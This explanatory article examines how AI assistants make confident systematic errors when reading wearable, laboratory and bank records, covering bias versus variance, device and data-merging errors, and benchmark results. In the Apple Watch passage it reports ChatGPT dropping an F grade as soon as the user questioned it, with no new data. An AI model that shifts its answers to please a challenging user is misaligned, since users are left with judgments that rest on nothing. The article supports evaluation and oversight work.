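# Detecting confident systematic errors in AI analysis of personal data

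## What is a confident systematic error, and why can't the user catch it?

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude can read a person's records (years of smartwatch measurements, laboratory results, doctors' notes, bank transactions) and answer questions about what they mean. Some of the answers are wrong. A *systematic error*, or *bias*, is an error that recurs in the same direction whenever the same kind of case comes up. The error is confident when the assistant presents the wrong answer with the same assurance as a right one. Such an error looks to the user like a sound finding because it is clear and specific, and the assistant repeats it when asked again.

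### The Apple Watch test

Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at The Washington Post, ran into this in January 2026. In his column, which also appeared in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data*, he connected ChatGPT Health, then open only through a waiting list, to his Apple Health app, which held 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements from ten years of wearing a watch. He first asked for recommendations and red flags. ChatGPT pointed to a "notable increase" in his resting heart rate, suggested he talk with his doctor, and praised his sleep and activity. He then asked for a grade. MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes the request more fully, as a score from A to F for a decade of cardiovascular health, with component scores and an evaluation of his longevity.

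The AI gave Fowler an F. When he asked whether he really deserved it, the AI immediately backed down, called the grades a "blunt, heuristic readout" of device data, and offered a more useful score if he connected his medical records. He did, and with his weight, blood pressure and cholesterol available, the grade rose to D.

Fowler's doctor thought the F was wrong. He said Fowler's risk of a heart attack was so low that his insurer probably wouldn't pay for the extra fitness test that could disprove the F. Eric Topol, a cardiologist at the Scripps Research Institute who works on longevity and AI in medicine, called the analysis "baseless". Much of it relied on VO2 max, the most oxygen a body can use during exercise, which the watch only estimates. It also relied on heart-rate variability, the variation in time between beats, which Topol considered too fuzzy to be the main basis for a verdict.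 When Fowler asked for a chart of his resting heart rate, he found that it jumped whenever he got a new watch, so the "notable increase" may have come at least partly from changing watches.

Claude gave the same heart a C and the VO2 max component a D+. Neither assistant suggested a test for lipoprotein(a), a blood marker of heart disease risk, but the doctor later ordered that test.

When Fowler repeated the question, ChatGPT's grade rose to C, and over further attempts it ranged from F to B. In some conversations ChatGPT didn't use his gender, age or recent vital signs, and in some it left out blood tests it had access to. Claude's grade varied less, from C to B-. Topol called the randomness "totally unacceptable" because it could frighten healthy people and reassure sick ones.

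OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce the swings. It said ChatGPT might weigh the connected sources slightly differently from one conversation to the next, and that it was working on more stable responses before a wider release. Anthropic said that chatbot outputs inherently vary, and that Claude can offer only general context for health data. Both companies said their products were in early testing and not meant for clinical assessment. Both products had still graded Fowler's heart in detail when asked, though they declined to estimate when he would die.

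The test used one man's data and one set of conversations, and OpenAI has since replaced the models behind the product, so it can't show how often current assistants go wrong. It is useful because it contains two faults that need different remedies, and Fowler could see only one of them.

### Bias and variance

The swing between F and B is *random error*, which is variation between answers to the same question on the same data. Fowler found it by asking again, which required no medical knowledge.

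The VO2 max estimate, by contrast, is stored in the record, so every conversation that uses it starts from the same number. Fowler reported that independent researchers had found such estimates to be low by an average of 13%. That figure probably comes from *Investigating the accuracy of Apple Watch VO2 max measurements* (Lambe, O'Grady and colleagues, 2025), which compared the watch with a treadmill test that measures the oxygen a runner consumes. Among the 28 people in the analysis, the watch's estimates averaged 43.3 millilitres of oxygen per kilogram of body weight per minute (the unit of every VO2 max figure below), and the laboratory measurements averaged 49.3.

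The 13.31% figure is the average size of the errors, regardless of direction. The bias is the difference of 6.07 between the two averages, or about 12%. The two percentages are close because nearly all the errors were underestimates. An average error of 6.92 and a bias of 6.07 imply that overestimates made up only about 6% of the total error.

Statisticians separate the two faults with an identity. Let θ be the true value, X the answer an assistant gives on one occasion, and μ the average of its answers over many occasions. The error X − θ is then the sum of (X − μ), the distance of this answer from the assistant's own average, and (μ − θ), the distance of that average from the truth. Square the sum and take the mean. The cross term vanishes, because X − μ averages to zero, and what remains is

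mean squared error = (μ − θ)² + mean of (X − μ)² = bias² + variance.

Suppose a man's true VO2 max is 40 and his watch reads 13% low, at 34.8. An assistant estimates his fitness from that reading, and its answers scatter around 34.8 with a standard deviation of 2. The bias is −5.2, which squares to 27.04, and the variance is 4. The mean squared error of a single answer is therefore 31.04, and bias accounts for 87% of it.

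Now he asks ten times and averages the answers. This cuts the variance to a tenth if the answers vary independently, but it doesn't change the bias.

| Answers averaged | Expected average | Standard error | 95% interval | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.8 | 2.0 | 30.9 to 38.7 | 31.0 |
| 10 | 34.8 | 0.63 | 33.6 to 36.0 | 27.4 |
| 100 | 34.8 | 0.20 | 34.4 to 35.2 | 27.1 |

After ten answers, the average is precise but wrong, with the true value more than eight standard errors away. Asking again narrows the interval around the wrong number, but the error never falls below the 27.04 that the bias contributes. The gap also matters medically. *Accuracy of VO2 max Estimates From Apple Watch Series 10* (Lambe, Schumann and colleagues, 2026) cites an 11% lower risk of death from any cause for each additional 3.5 units of VO2 max, and concludes that a bias of about 6 could move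 a person by two or three bands on a standard fitness scale.

OpenAI promised more stable responses, which would reduce the variance but wouldn't stop an assistant from reading too much into a VO2 max estimate. Stable responses would also remove the one sign that made Fowler suspicious, because a D every time would have been harder to doubt than grades that ranged from F to B. Claude's narrower range of grades isn't evidence of a smaller bias, since it used the same estimate.

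Whether an error counts as random or systematic depends on what repeats. In the Series 10 study, with 35 people in the analysis, the watch read 6.25 too low on average, and individual misses scattered around that average with a standard deviation of 6.11. Squared, those are 39 and 37, so roughly half of the squared error was common to the group and half differed from person to person. Lambe and colleagues point out that individual error shrinks at scale, which is why they think the watch may suit large research trials. A user is not a large trial. One wearer's reading may be ten too low and another's two too high, and every answer an assistant computes from a given reading inherits its particular miss. For the person asking, the scatter between people behaves like bias too. (How steady one wearer's miss is over months is unknown. The Series 10 study found no independent test of the watch's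 reliability over time.)

Nobody knows how far off Fowler's own reading was, because he never took the treadmill test. Both samples were mostly fit people, and in the Series 10 study the gap was 7.8 among the fitter participants and only 2.4 among the less fit, though those subgroups were small. A low reading may explain much of his F or very little of it. Fowler's test of ChatGPT does establish that it was wrong to treat an estimate with errors of this size as a clear signal.

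### Truth, confidence and who is watching

*Ground truth* is the correct answer, established independently of the assistant. For VO2 max, it is the result of a laboratory treadmill test, which itself has an error of about 5%. For "how is my heart?", it is harder to establish. Ideally it would be what happens to the person over the following decades, but in practice the judgment of a doctor who knows the patient has to substitute for that, as it did for Fowler.

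*Confidence* is the chance of being right that the assistant states or implies for its answer. It can be an explicit percentage, but more often the wording implies it, and a letter grade with no range implies considerable confidence. *Calibration* is how well stated confidence matches results. If an assistant is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. A single answer can't show whether an assistant is well calibrated, because checking requires many answers and the ground truth for each.

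Bias ruins calibration when the stated confidence reflects only the variance. An assistant that gave the man in the example a 95% interval of 33.6 to 36.0 would be wrong about him nearly every time. The Series 10 results suggest a much wider interval. For about 95% of people like those in the study, the laboratory value was between 6 below the watch reading and 18 above it, so a reading of 34.8 is compatible with a true value from about 29 to 53.

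An *overseer* is anyone responsible for judging an assistant's work across many users, such as its developer, a regulator, a clinician, or an outside tester. Overseers can compare the answers many people received with the ground truth for each person, which no user can do.

### Which assistants read personal records

Few people could have repeated Fowler's test when OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on January 7, because it was open only to a limited group (*Introducing ChatGPT Health*, 2026). On July 23, OpenAI opened it to US adults on the web and iPhone, including those with free accounts (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). It connects to Apple Health, medical records from US hospital systems, and the private services One Medical and Function Health. US Android users began getting access in late November through Health Connect, Google's channel for sharing health data between apps, which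 brings in data from wearables such as Garmin, Oura and WHOOP (Faisal, *ChatGPT Health Comes to Android*, 2026). Earlier that month, OpenAI was also preparing the Android app to read current and past data from Google Health, according to Gangwar (*ChatGPT could soon turn your Android health data into something you can actually use*, 2026). Ubergizmo found no release date for any country outside the United States (*OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Health To Mac, Android, And More Platforms*, 2026).

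In January, Anthropic let anyone with a paid account connect Claude to their Apple Health and Health Connect data. Syed Mohiuddin, the company's health lead, said in an interview that AI can already help with administrative work, but that acting for patients requires more complete records and stronger validation (Deans, 2026, *Anthropic's health lead puts paperwork ahead of autonomous care decisions*).

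Bank records followed in May, when OpenAI let American subscribers to its $100-a-month plan link accounts at more than 12,000 financial institutions, Quartz reported. ChatGPT can read balances, transactions, investments and debts but can't move money. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) show that the company extended the feature to free US accounts on October 2, shortly after it added credit scores for paying users.

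### Why the user cannot check

OpenAI advises people to verify important information and check details against the original source. That works for some questions. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Can Now Connect to Your Financial Accounts for Budgeting Advice* lists sample questions from the finance launch. One asks what a recent vacation actually cost, which a user can check in half an hour by adding up the charges on a bank statement. Another asks for the biggest risk in the user's portfolio, which the user can't look up on any statement.

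Checking a VO2 max figure against its source falsely reassures the user if the source is the watch, because the number will match even when it is biased. Catching the bias takes a reference measurement from outside the record, but the treadmill test that provides one is expensive and rare in routine care. A second assistant reading the same watch data can't replace that measurement, as Claude's D+ shows.

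The user may also lack the expertise to recognize an error. Fowler tests technology professionally, but he still needed a cardiologist to tell him that heart-rate variability was a poor basis for a verdict. Omissions are even harder to catch because the user sees nothing to object to. Fowler learned that a lipoprotein(a) test might be worth having only because his doctor ordered one. Challenging the assistant is a poor substitute for knowing the subject. When Fowler questioned his F, the assistant backed down without any new data, so its revised answer was no better supported than the original grade.

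The volume of data stops most people from redoing the work. Nobody will go through 6 million heartbeat measurements by hand, and a summary hides errors in the analysis behind it. Fowler did catch the jumps in his resting heart rate, but he had to ask for the right chart and remember when he had bought each watch.

Experience doesn't correct the error either, at least not soon. Someone who gets a wrong weather forecast finds out the next day, but someone who gets a wrong grade for heart health may wait thirty years, and even then a single outcome is weak evidence. Suppose a user's true chance of a heart attack over the next decade is 2% and the assistant's answer implies 6%. Under either figure, the user probably won't have a heart attack, so after ten years of worry they still can't tell which was right. An overseer could tell from a thousand such users, because about 20 would have heart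 attacks if the risk were 2% and about 60 if it were 6%, but only if the overseer had kept the assistant's answers and could find out what happened to those users.

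## Where do systematic errors enter the analysis of personal records?

A personal record goes through five steps before it becomes advice. An instrument takes a measurement, and software exports it and merges it with others. The assistant then calculates something from the merged data, compares the result with a group or a range, and explains what the comparison means. A bias can start at any step, and later steps usually pass it on because a number alone doesn't show how it was produced.

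The table shows the expected pattern of errors from each main source, when one user repeats a question and across users. The last column matters to overseers because errors that differ between users may cancel out in the overseers' averages, while errors that repeat across users will show up once overseers have the ground truth for a sample.

| Step | Example | If the same user asks again | Among other users |
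|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | A watch reads VO2 max low | Identical, because the reading is in the record | Same direction for most fit wearers, different size |
| Merging | A new device shifts the baseline | Identical shift in the data | Similar for people who made the same switch |
| Merging | A file adds phone steps to watch steps | Identical | Always too high, by different amounts |
| Calculation | The assistant counts a card payment as spending | Often the same, but a new run may use another rule | Same direction for everyone who pays off a linked card |
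| Comparison | A healthy person gets a flag by chance | Identical, because the flag is in the record | Different tests, similar rate |
| Comparison | The model recalls a range instead of reading the laboratory's own | May change | Similar for everyone who uses the model |
| Interpretation | The model expects a familiar relationship | Usually the same | Same direction for everyone whose data break the pattern |
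| Interpretation | The model adopts the user's framing | Usually the same if the wording is the same | Differs with the wording |
| Interpretation | The model turns noise into a story | The story may change | Different stories, same habit |

### Instruments

The direction of an instrument's bias can depend on who wears it. *Assessing the Accuracy of Smartwatch-Based Estimation of Maximum Oxygen Uptake* tested the Apple Watch Series 7 on 19 people and found its VO2 max estimates 4.5 too low on average, whereas Apple's validation study had reported a bias of 1.2 to 1.4. The error averaged 11% among people in poor shape and 21% among people in excellent shape. Lambe and colleagues note that in the Series 7 study the watch tended to underestimate VO2 max in fit people and overestimate it in unfit people. They suggest that algorithms built on population averages may be the cause.

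Suppose an algorithm starts from the average for people of the user's age and sex, m, and moves only a fraction k of the way towards the user's true value θ. Its estimate is m + k(θ − m), so its error is −(1 − k)(θ − m). With an average of 40 and k = 0.6, a runner with a true value of 55 gets 49, which is 6 too low, and a sedentary person with a true value of 30 gets 34, which is 4 too high. The sedentary person has more to gain from a warning but is told they are fitter than they are. The evidence for overestimates in unfit people is thin, though. The Series 10 study by Lambe and colleagues included only two people at or below the 40th percentile for fitness. It also found a larger gap in women (8.6) than in men (3.8), but the women were fitter, and the sample was too small to tell whether sex or fitness explained the difference.

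The same laboratory later compared Google's Pixel Watch 3 with a treadmill test in 26 people (Lambe, Schumann and colleagues, 2026, *The accuracy of VO2 max, heart rate and energy expenditure measurements*). The average error was −0.53, too small to distinguish from zero. But individual errors had a standard deviation of 6.14, about the same as for the Series 10, so a particular wearer's reading could still be well off.

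For heart-rate variability, Dial, Hollander and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of nocturnal resting heart rate and heart rate variability*, compared five wearables with a chest-strap electrocardiogram, which records the heart's electrical signal. Thirteen healthy adults wore them over 536 nights. The average size of the error ranged from 6% for the fourth-generation Oura ring to 16% for the Polar Grit X Pro watch. The biases were between 0.8 and 4.7 milliseconds, but the paper doesn't define which way it subtracted, so their direction is unclear. (For the Polar watch, the bias and its limits of agreement have conflicting signs.)

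*Pulse vs. R-R Interval* found that the Garmin Forerunner 955's heart-rate variability readings were highly repeatable but had a proportional bias, an error that changes with the size of the true value. A user who tested the watch by taking a second reading would get a similar result and wrongly conclude that it was accurate.

Some sleep trackers overestimate deep sleep, while others underestimate it. *A performance validation of six commercial wrist-worn wearable sleep-tracking devices* (Schyvens, Peters and colleagues, 2025) reports on 62 adults, some with suspected sleep apnea, who each wore two to four devices for one night in a sleep laboratory. Technicians measured brain activity, eye movements and muscle tone to establish the true sleep stages. *Accuracy of Three Commercial Wearable Devices for Sleep Tracking in Healthy Adults* (Robbins, Weaver and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar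 study of 35 people without sleep disorders. The table shows the average error in minutes of deep sleep per night.

| Device | Schyvens and colleagues | Robbins and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Watch Series 8 | −25 | −43 |
| Fitbit Sense (Sense 2 in the second study) | −4, not significant | −15 |
| Fitbit Charge 5 | −2, not significant | not tested |
| WHOOP 4.0 | +31 | not tested |
| Garmin Vivosmart 4 | +44 | not tested |
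| Oura Ring Gen3 | not tested | no significant difference |

These errors are large, since true deep sleep in the first study averaged between 61 and 76 minutes, depending on which participants wore the device. An assistant that compares everyone with the same norm would tend to tell Apple wearers that they are short of deep sleep and WHOOP wearers that they have plenty. Apple (2025) reports that its algorithm's most common mistake is to label deep sleep as "core" sleep, Apple's name for light sleep. This may explain why the watch in the study by Robbins and colleagues underestimated deep sleep by 43 minutes and overestimated light sleep by 45 minutes.

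All six devices in the study by Schyvens and colleagues underestimated time awake, by 12 to 40 minutes. *Keeping Pace with Wearables*, a review of earlier reviews, also found that trackers mostly overestimate sleep and underestimate time awake. According to *A guide to consumer-grade wearables in cardiovascular clinical care and population health*, the devices misclassify lying still as sleep. If so, the error is probably worst for people with insomnia, who spend the most time lying still and awake.

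Energy use has the least stable bias of the four measures. In *Body fat, skin tone, and the accuracy of smartwatch caloric expenditure estimates* (Kostrna, Oparina and colleagues, 2026), 58 adults cycled for ten minutes, with five minutes of rest before and after, while wearing four watches and a device that measured their breathing. On average, Garmin's watch overestimated the energy used by 69 kilocalories, Samsung's by 57 and Apple's by 22. Fitbit's bias was 129, the largest of the four, but it fell to 3 when the researchers removed seven readings that were more than 4.5 times the measured value. The percentage error grew with body fat for every brand.

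The error in calorie estimates varies with conditions. On a treadmill, the Pixel Watch 3 underestimated energy use by 8 kilocalories, a difference that could be chance. In *Criterion Validity of Smartwatches for Measuring Heart Rate and Energy Expenditure*, watches from Apple, Samsung and Garmin substantially overestimated it during resistance exercise. One of the reviews summarized in *Can consumer wearables support outpatient health monitoring* found that the Apple Watch overestimated energy use in women and underestimated it in men. In *Comparison of smartwatch-derived energy expenditure estimation during outdoor activities*, a watch in walking mode had an average error of 13% during everyday walking, 2.7 times lower than that of a watch in generic mode. An assistant therefore can't apply one correction to a column of calories without knowing the device, the activity, the mode and something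 about the wearer's body.

### Exporting and merging

An analysis can reduce the effect of a biased instrument by comparing a person with their *personal baseline* (their own usual range on a measure) instead of a population average. If the watch's error is a constant b, the change between two readings is (θ₂ + b) − (θ₁ + b) = θ₂ − θ₁, and the bias cancels. But if the second reading comes from a device with error b′, the apparent change is θ₂ − θ₁ + (b′ − b), and the difference between the devices looks like a change in the person.

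That difference can be large. Going by the two averages, someone who replaced an Apple Watch Series 10 with a Pixel Watch 3 would appear to gain 5.7 units of VO2 max without any training. This figure is rough because the two studies tested different people, although their treadmill averages were close (51.5 and 50.6). By the same reasoning, switching from the Apple Watch Series 8 to the WHOOP 4.0 would appear to add about 57 minutes of deep sleep a night. Staying with one brand doesn't prevent the problem. In The Philadelphia Inquirer, Fowler described jumps in resting heart rate with each new Apple Watch.

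The algorithm can also change while the watch stays the same. When Apple's sleep tracking came out in 2020, it could only tell sleep from waking. Apple added sleep stages in 2022 and released improvements in 2024 and 2025. An assistant that looks for trends across those years may mistake the effect of a software update for a change in the person's sleep.

Merging also combines measures that have the same name but different definitions. Dial and colleagues explain that Garmin's Fenix 6 defines resting heart rate as the lowest 30-minute average in 24 hours, while the Polar watch uses the first four hours of sleep and WHOOP gives extra weight to the last period of deep sleep. The Withings Scanwatch reports deep and REM sleep together as deep sleep. In the study by Schyvens and colleagues, this total averaged 217 minutes a night, about three times the true amount of deep sleep in the other devices'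 groups.

Heart-rate variability has two common formulas. The first, used by the five devices that Dial and colleagues tested, takes the difference between each gap between heartbeats and the next, then calculates the square root of the average squared difference. The second, used for the values Apple Health stores, is the standard deviation of the gaps. If one person's gaps alternate between 800 and 900 milliseconds, the first formula gives 100 and the second gives 50. If another person's gaps drift from 800 to 850, 900 and 950, the results are 50 and 56. The two formulas rank these people in opposite orders, so a chart that joins Apple data to data from one of the tested devices, such as Oura, has a break that isn't caused by a change in health.

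Duplicate sources can only raise a total. An iPhone and an Apple Watch both count steps. Apple's Health app merges their counts, but the raw export contains the entries from both. If a person walks 8,000 steps wearing the watch and carries the phone for 6,000 of them, adding the entries gives 14,000. The excess begins on the day the person bought the watch, so it looks as if the person suddenly became more motivated to walk.

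Missing days can push an average either way. Gaps are common even under supervision. Schyvens and colleagues lost all or part of the night's data for 15 of 35 people wearing the Apple Watch and 18 of 43 wearing the Garmin, although staff had charged and synced the devices. If a file stores a lost night as zero, a person who sleeps seven hours but loses two nights a week appears to average five hours. Leaving out the lost nights gives the right average only if they resemble the others. Someone who takes the watch off when ill, for example, has a record made up of healthy days. In the Pixel Watch 3 study, 8 of 34 people got no VO2 max estimate because they wore the watch too little or recorded too few outdoor runs. A missing estimate may mean that the user has stopped exercising, which is when the true value is likely to fall.

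Time zone errors mostly move data rather than add or remove it. Many systems store times in Coordinated Universal Time, where midnight is 4 p.m. in California in winter. An assistant that doesn't convert the times will put a 5 p.m. Sunday run on Monday, and so in the following week. The yearly total is still right, but any claim about weekends or the day after exercise may be wrong. The error affects every user in that zone who runs at that hour, and it recurs whenever the assistant skips the conversion.

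Laboratory results have a similar problem with units. American laboratories usually report glucose in milligrams per decilitre and most other countries use millimoles per litre, so the same result can appear as 90 or as 5. A factor of 18 is easy to notice, but a unit error is harder to spot with lipoprotein(a), the test that Fowler's doctor ordered. Some laboratories report it in milligrams per decilitre and others in nanomoles per litre, and the numbers differ by a factor of only about two to two and a half. A common threshold for raised risk is 50 milligrams per decilitre, or 125 nanomoles per litre. A result of 50 is therefore a warning only if the unit is milligrams per decilitre, and a user who changes laboratories may seem to have doubled their level.

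### Adding up money

Financial records raise fewer questions about measurement because banks record exactly how much money moved, but it is harder to work out what each transaction was for. In *What ChatGPT’s new experience signals for digital finance*, Robinson (2026) calls bank transaction descriptions "fragmented, inconsistent, and often cryptic". Robinson is chief technology officer of Plaid, the company that connects bank accounts to ChatGPT. He reports that the accuracy of Plaid's own model in classifying income improved by 48%, but doesn't give the error rate before or after, so it's unclear how many mistakes remain.

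The simplest bias is double counting, which can occur even when transaction descriptions are clear. Suppose a user buys $3,000 of goods on a credit card in a month and then pays the bill from a checking account. Both accounts show $3,000 going out. If the assistant adds up all the outflows, it reports $6,000 of spending instead of $3,000.

An analysis can fix this by treating card payments as transfers between the user's own accounts and leaving them out, but only if the user has linked the card account as well as the checking account.

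| Treatment of the $3,000 payment | Card account linked | Card account not linked |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as spending | $6,000 | $3,000 |
| Counts as a transfer | $3,000 | $0 |

Each rule gives the right total in only one column. A developer who tested only users with every account linked would choose the second rule, which would then omit the spending on any card a user hadn't linked. The first rule gets the total right when the card isn't linked, but the assistant has only a single $3,000 payment and can't see what the user bought.

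Other transfers cause the same kind of error. If an assistant counts $500 a month moved into savings as spending, it will overstate spending most for the users who save the most. Refunds can also cause errors. Suppose the user's $3,000 of purchases includes a $400 coat that they return, so their true spending is $2,600. Ignoring the refund leaves the total at $3,000, and code that drops minus signs before adding gives $3,400. Recording the refund as income overstates both income and spending by $400, but the errors cancel in the monthly balance, where a careful user would be most likely to look.

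Miscategorized transactions distort the totals for each category but not the overall total. For example, a television bought at a supermarket can be counted as groceries. If a user pays rent through a payment app and the assistant treats the payment as a transfer to a friend, the user's housing costs appear to be zero, and the assistant will greatly overestimate what they can afford. A rule that assigns categories by merchant name repeats the same mistake for every customer of that merchant on every run. If the model instead guesses each category anew on each run, some of these errors will vary between runs, which gives the user a chance to spot them.

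A user can catch most of these errors with a bank statement, but only if the total looks suspicious enough to check. A biased spending total is less likely to look suspicious than a missing salary. People tend to underestimate what they spend, so they may believe a total of $6,000 even if it is higher than they expected.

### The comparison group

To interpret a number, even a correct one, the assistant has to compare it with something, such as a fitness scale that ranks a person among people of the same age and sex. In the Series 10 study, the watch put 5 of 35 people in the right band of such a scale and 18 two or more bands away. The Pixel Watch 3 put 8 of 26 in the right band and 4 two or more bands away. Individual errors were about equally scattered in the two studies, so the Apple watch's bias probably accounts for much of the difference. Leaving out age or sex, as ChatGPT did in some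 of Fowler's conversations, also changes the comparison group, though that error appeared in some runs and not others.

Laboratory test results are usually compared with a reference range. A laboratory typically sets one by testing healthy people and taking the middle 95% of their results. Laboratories use different equipment, methods and volunteers, so their ranges differ. If one laboratory's upper limit for a liver enzyme is 40 and another's is 55, a result of 48 is high at the first and normal at the second. An assistant that applies a range it learned in training, instead of the one on the report, can label a normal result abnormal or an abnormal result normal, and it will probably make the same mistake for many users of the same laboratory.

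The definition also guarantees false alarms. On any one test, 5% of healthy people fall outside the range. If a healthy person takes 20 independent tests, the chance that all 20 results fall inside is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The chance of at least one flag is therefore

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64%.

If a healthy person takes 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of being flagged, the expected number of flags is 20 × 0.05 = 1. The chance of at least one flag is about 64%, and the chance of two or more is about 26%. Real tests are often related. For example, a person with low haemoglobin usually has a low red-cell volume too. This tends to concentrate the flags in fewer people, which lowers the 64% but leaves the expected number at one. If the tests are close to independent, an assistant that explains every flag as a finding will worry more than half of the healthy people who take such a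 panel.

A repeat test clears up only some of these flags. A healthy person whose usual level sits just above the limit will be flagged nearly every time, and the repeated flags will look like confirmation. A population range can also miss a large change. If the range runs from 10 to 40 and a person's usual level of 12 rises to 30, the result has more than doubled but isn't flagged. A personal baseline handles both cases better.

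To use a baseline, an assistant needs to know how much a person's results vary when nothing is wrong. Suppose someone's results on one test vary around their usual level with a standard deviation of 5%, and the laboratory's measurement error has a standard deviation of 3%. The combined standard deviation is √(5² + 3²) = 5.8%. The difference between two results has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or 8.2%, so about 95% of chance differences are within 1.96 × 8.2 = 16%. If an assistant calls a 10% rise a trend, it may be describing chance variation that the next test will reverse.

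Choosing which results to follow up adds another bias, *regression to the mean*, the tendency for an extreme result to be followed by one closer to average. Suppose people's usual cholesterol levels average 200 with a standard deviation of 30, and single readings scatter around each person's usual level with a standard deviation of 15. Differences between people account for 900/(900 + 225) = 80% of the variance in single readings. If the levels follow a normal distribution, a person with a reading of 260 has an expected usual level of 200 + 0.8 × 60 = 248. A second reading will be 12 points lower on average even if the person does nothing.

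People usually change something after a bad result. If a user started eating oats between two cholesterol tests and the second reading was lower, the assistant may well credit the oats. One user's second reading could go either way, but across everyone who retests after a high reading, the error consistently favours whatever they tried. Both results also remain in each user's record for every later conversation. An overseer could measure the effect in people who retested without changing anything.

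### What the model adds

The errors described so far could also occur in a human's analysis or an ordinary spreadsheet. A language model can add others because it has learned what records like these usually mean, such as that exercise lowers resting heart rate and alcohol disrupts sleep. Those relationships hold for most people, so a model that expects them will usually be right, even when it barely uses the data. Suppose nine users in ten fit the expected pattern. A model that reports that pattern for everyone will be right 90% of the time, and every mistake will wrongly assign the pattern to a user whose body or habits are unusual. Asking the model again won't help those users much, because its expectation stays the same. Switching to a different model may not help either, if both learned from similar text.

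The user's question can also bias the answer. *Performance Evaluation of GPT-5, Grok 4, and DeepSeek R1* (2026) gave three models from mid-2025 the blood counts and symptoms of 100 patients with blood disorders, along with the doctor's initial suspicion. GPT-5's first diagnosis was right in 93% of cases. When the researchers removed only the doctor's suspicion, it was right in 79%. DeepSeek R1 fell from 92% to 77% and Grok 4 from 89% to 72%.

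This is good evidence that the models rely on what they're told, but weaker evidence of harm, since using a doctor's opinion is sensible and the experiment didn't test wrong suspicions. However, a patient who asks an assistant about their own results also supplies a suspicion, and theirs is less likely to be a good one. The same person with the same data could ask "Is my thyroid making me tired?" or "Am I training too hard?" If the model follows the framing, each question will tend to produce its own consistent answer, and a user who asks only one won't see the conflict. Across users the error has no fixed direction, except among people who share the same worry.

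In the same study, all three models sometimes inferred a disease from an isolated result without relating it to the rest of the case. The researchers had banned disclaimers and asked for the most probable judgment, which may have encouraged this. They had also excluded patients with normal blood counts, so the study can't show how often the models would find a disease in a healthy person. By the arithmetic above, a healthy person may well have one or two flagged results.

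Wearable data gives a model much more noise to explain. Twenty daily measures make 190 pairs. If none of the measures are related, and each day is independent of the last, about nine or ten pairs will still pass the usual 5% test for a correlation. When a user asks an assistant for patterns, it will therefore have some to report, and a fluent model can offer an explanation for any of them. For example, it could attribute a rise in resting heart rate during a holiday to travel and late nights, or a fall to rest.

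The coincidences in a person's records stay the same from one run to the next, but the assistant may pick a different one each time or explain the same one differently. Coincidences also differ between users, so one person is told that coffee ruins their sleep and another that walking improves it. An overseer who averages such claims across users may find no common direction. The bias is in how often the assistant reports a pattern, and measuring it requires data that the overseer knows contains no real pattern.

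## How accurate are assistants on records with known answers?

In a *known-answer test*, the tester fixes the correct answers before the assistant sees the questions. The tester can use a program to calculate the answers from real people's data, or can invent people, write down what each of them did every day, and generate the readings their devices would have reported. Real data contains real noise, but errors from a device such as a watch also end up in the answer key. With invented people, the tester can plant a fault in the readings and check whether it leads the assistant to a wrong answer.

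### Real users, calculated answers

*WearableQA* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,084 multiple-choice questions about 200 real users. Each user's record holds up to 500 days of 16 daily measures, such as steps, sleep and resting heart rate, plus 17 blood markers and basic demographics. Every question has ten options, so random guessing would get about 10% right.

A program computes the answers. To find which two signals move together most closely, for example, it calculates the correlation for each candidate pair at shifts of up to three days and picks the strongest. Some questions apply relationships from published research, each supported by at least two independent studies. Others come from patterns in the users' own data, which had to pass several filters. A correlation had to reach at least 0.5 in size and keep the same sign in both halves of a 28-day window. In comparisons,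 the right option had to beat the runner-up by 0.15. The result also had to hold when any single day was removed and in at least 80% of 30 random resamplings of the days. The researchers then recalculated each statistic after mismatching users, and kept a pattern only if it was at most a fifth as common in the mismatched data as in the real data.

These filters make the answer key dependable, but Lee and colleagues discarded users whose data gave an ambiguous answer, so the test doesn't measure whether a model can recognize ambiguity. The key also treats the watch's estimates as correct. If a VO2 max estimate is 6 units too low, a model that reads it correctly still gets full marks.

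The researchers tested 14 models, most of them a generation or more behind those on sale in December 2026. The table shows the percentage of right answers for six of the 14.

| Model | All questions | Data questions | Health questions | Familiar pairs | User-specific pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.9 | 75.4 | 67.8 | 98 | 94 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.2 | 57.1 | 66.3 | 71 | 67 |
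| GPT-5.4 | 51.2 | 45.0 | 63.5 | 63 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.6 | 47.5 | 56.8 | 88 | 36 |
| GPT-4o | 34.7 | 25.3 | 53.5 | 51 | 15 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 19.6 | 13.6 | 31.7 | 19 | 6 |

Data questions require a calculation, such as counting unusual days, and health questions require an interpretation. Every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on the health questions. The two sets aren't equally hard, so the gap is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a model can give users a sensible explanation of a number it got wrong.

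Much of the difficulty with data questions is arithmetic. When Lee and colleagues let GPT-5.4 write and run Python code, its overall score rose from 51.2% to 71.3%. Its score on data questions rose from 45.0% to 72.9%, while its score on health questions rose only from 63.5% to 68.1%. Laying out the same numbers differently hardly changed the overall score, but replacing them with charts cut it to 37% or less.

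The last two columns of the table compare two kinds of strongly correlated pairs to test whether models answer from expectation. Some pairs are familiar, such as steps and calories burned through activity, which almost have to rise together. Others, such as resting heart rate and stress, are correlated in a particular user's data, but a model can't assume that without checking the data. GPT-5.4 scored 63% on the familiar pairs and 15% on the user-specific ones.

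The test had only 102 familiar questions and 29 user-specific ones, and the published percentages seem to be midpoints of confidence intervals. Converted back to counts on that basis, they show that GPT-5.4 got 65 of the 102 right and 3 of the 29, which is what guessing would give. Gemini 3.1 Pro got every question right in both groups. So answering from expectation is a fault of particular models, and Claude Opus 4.6, which was almost equally accurate in both groups, made its mistakes for some other reason.

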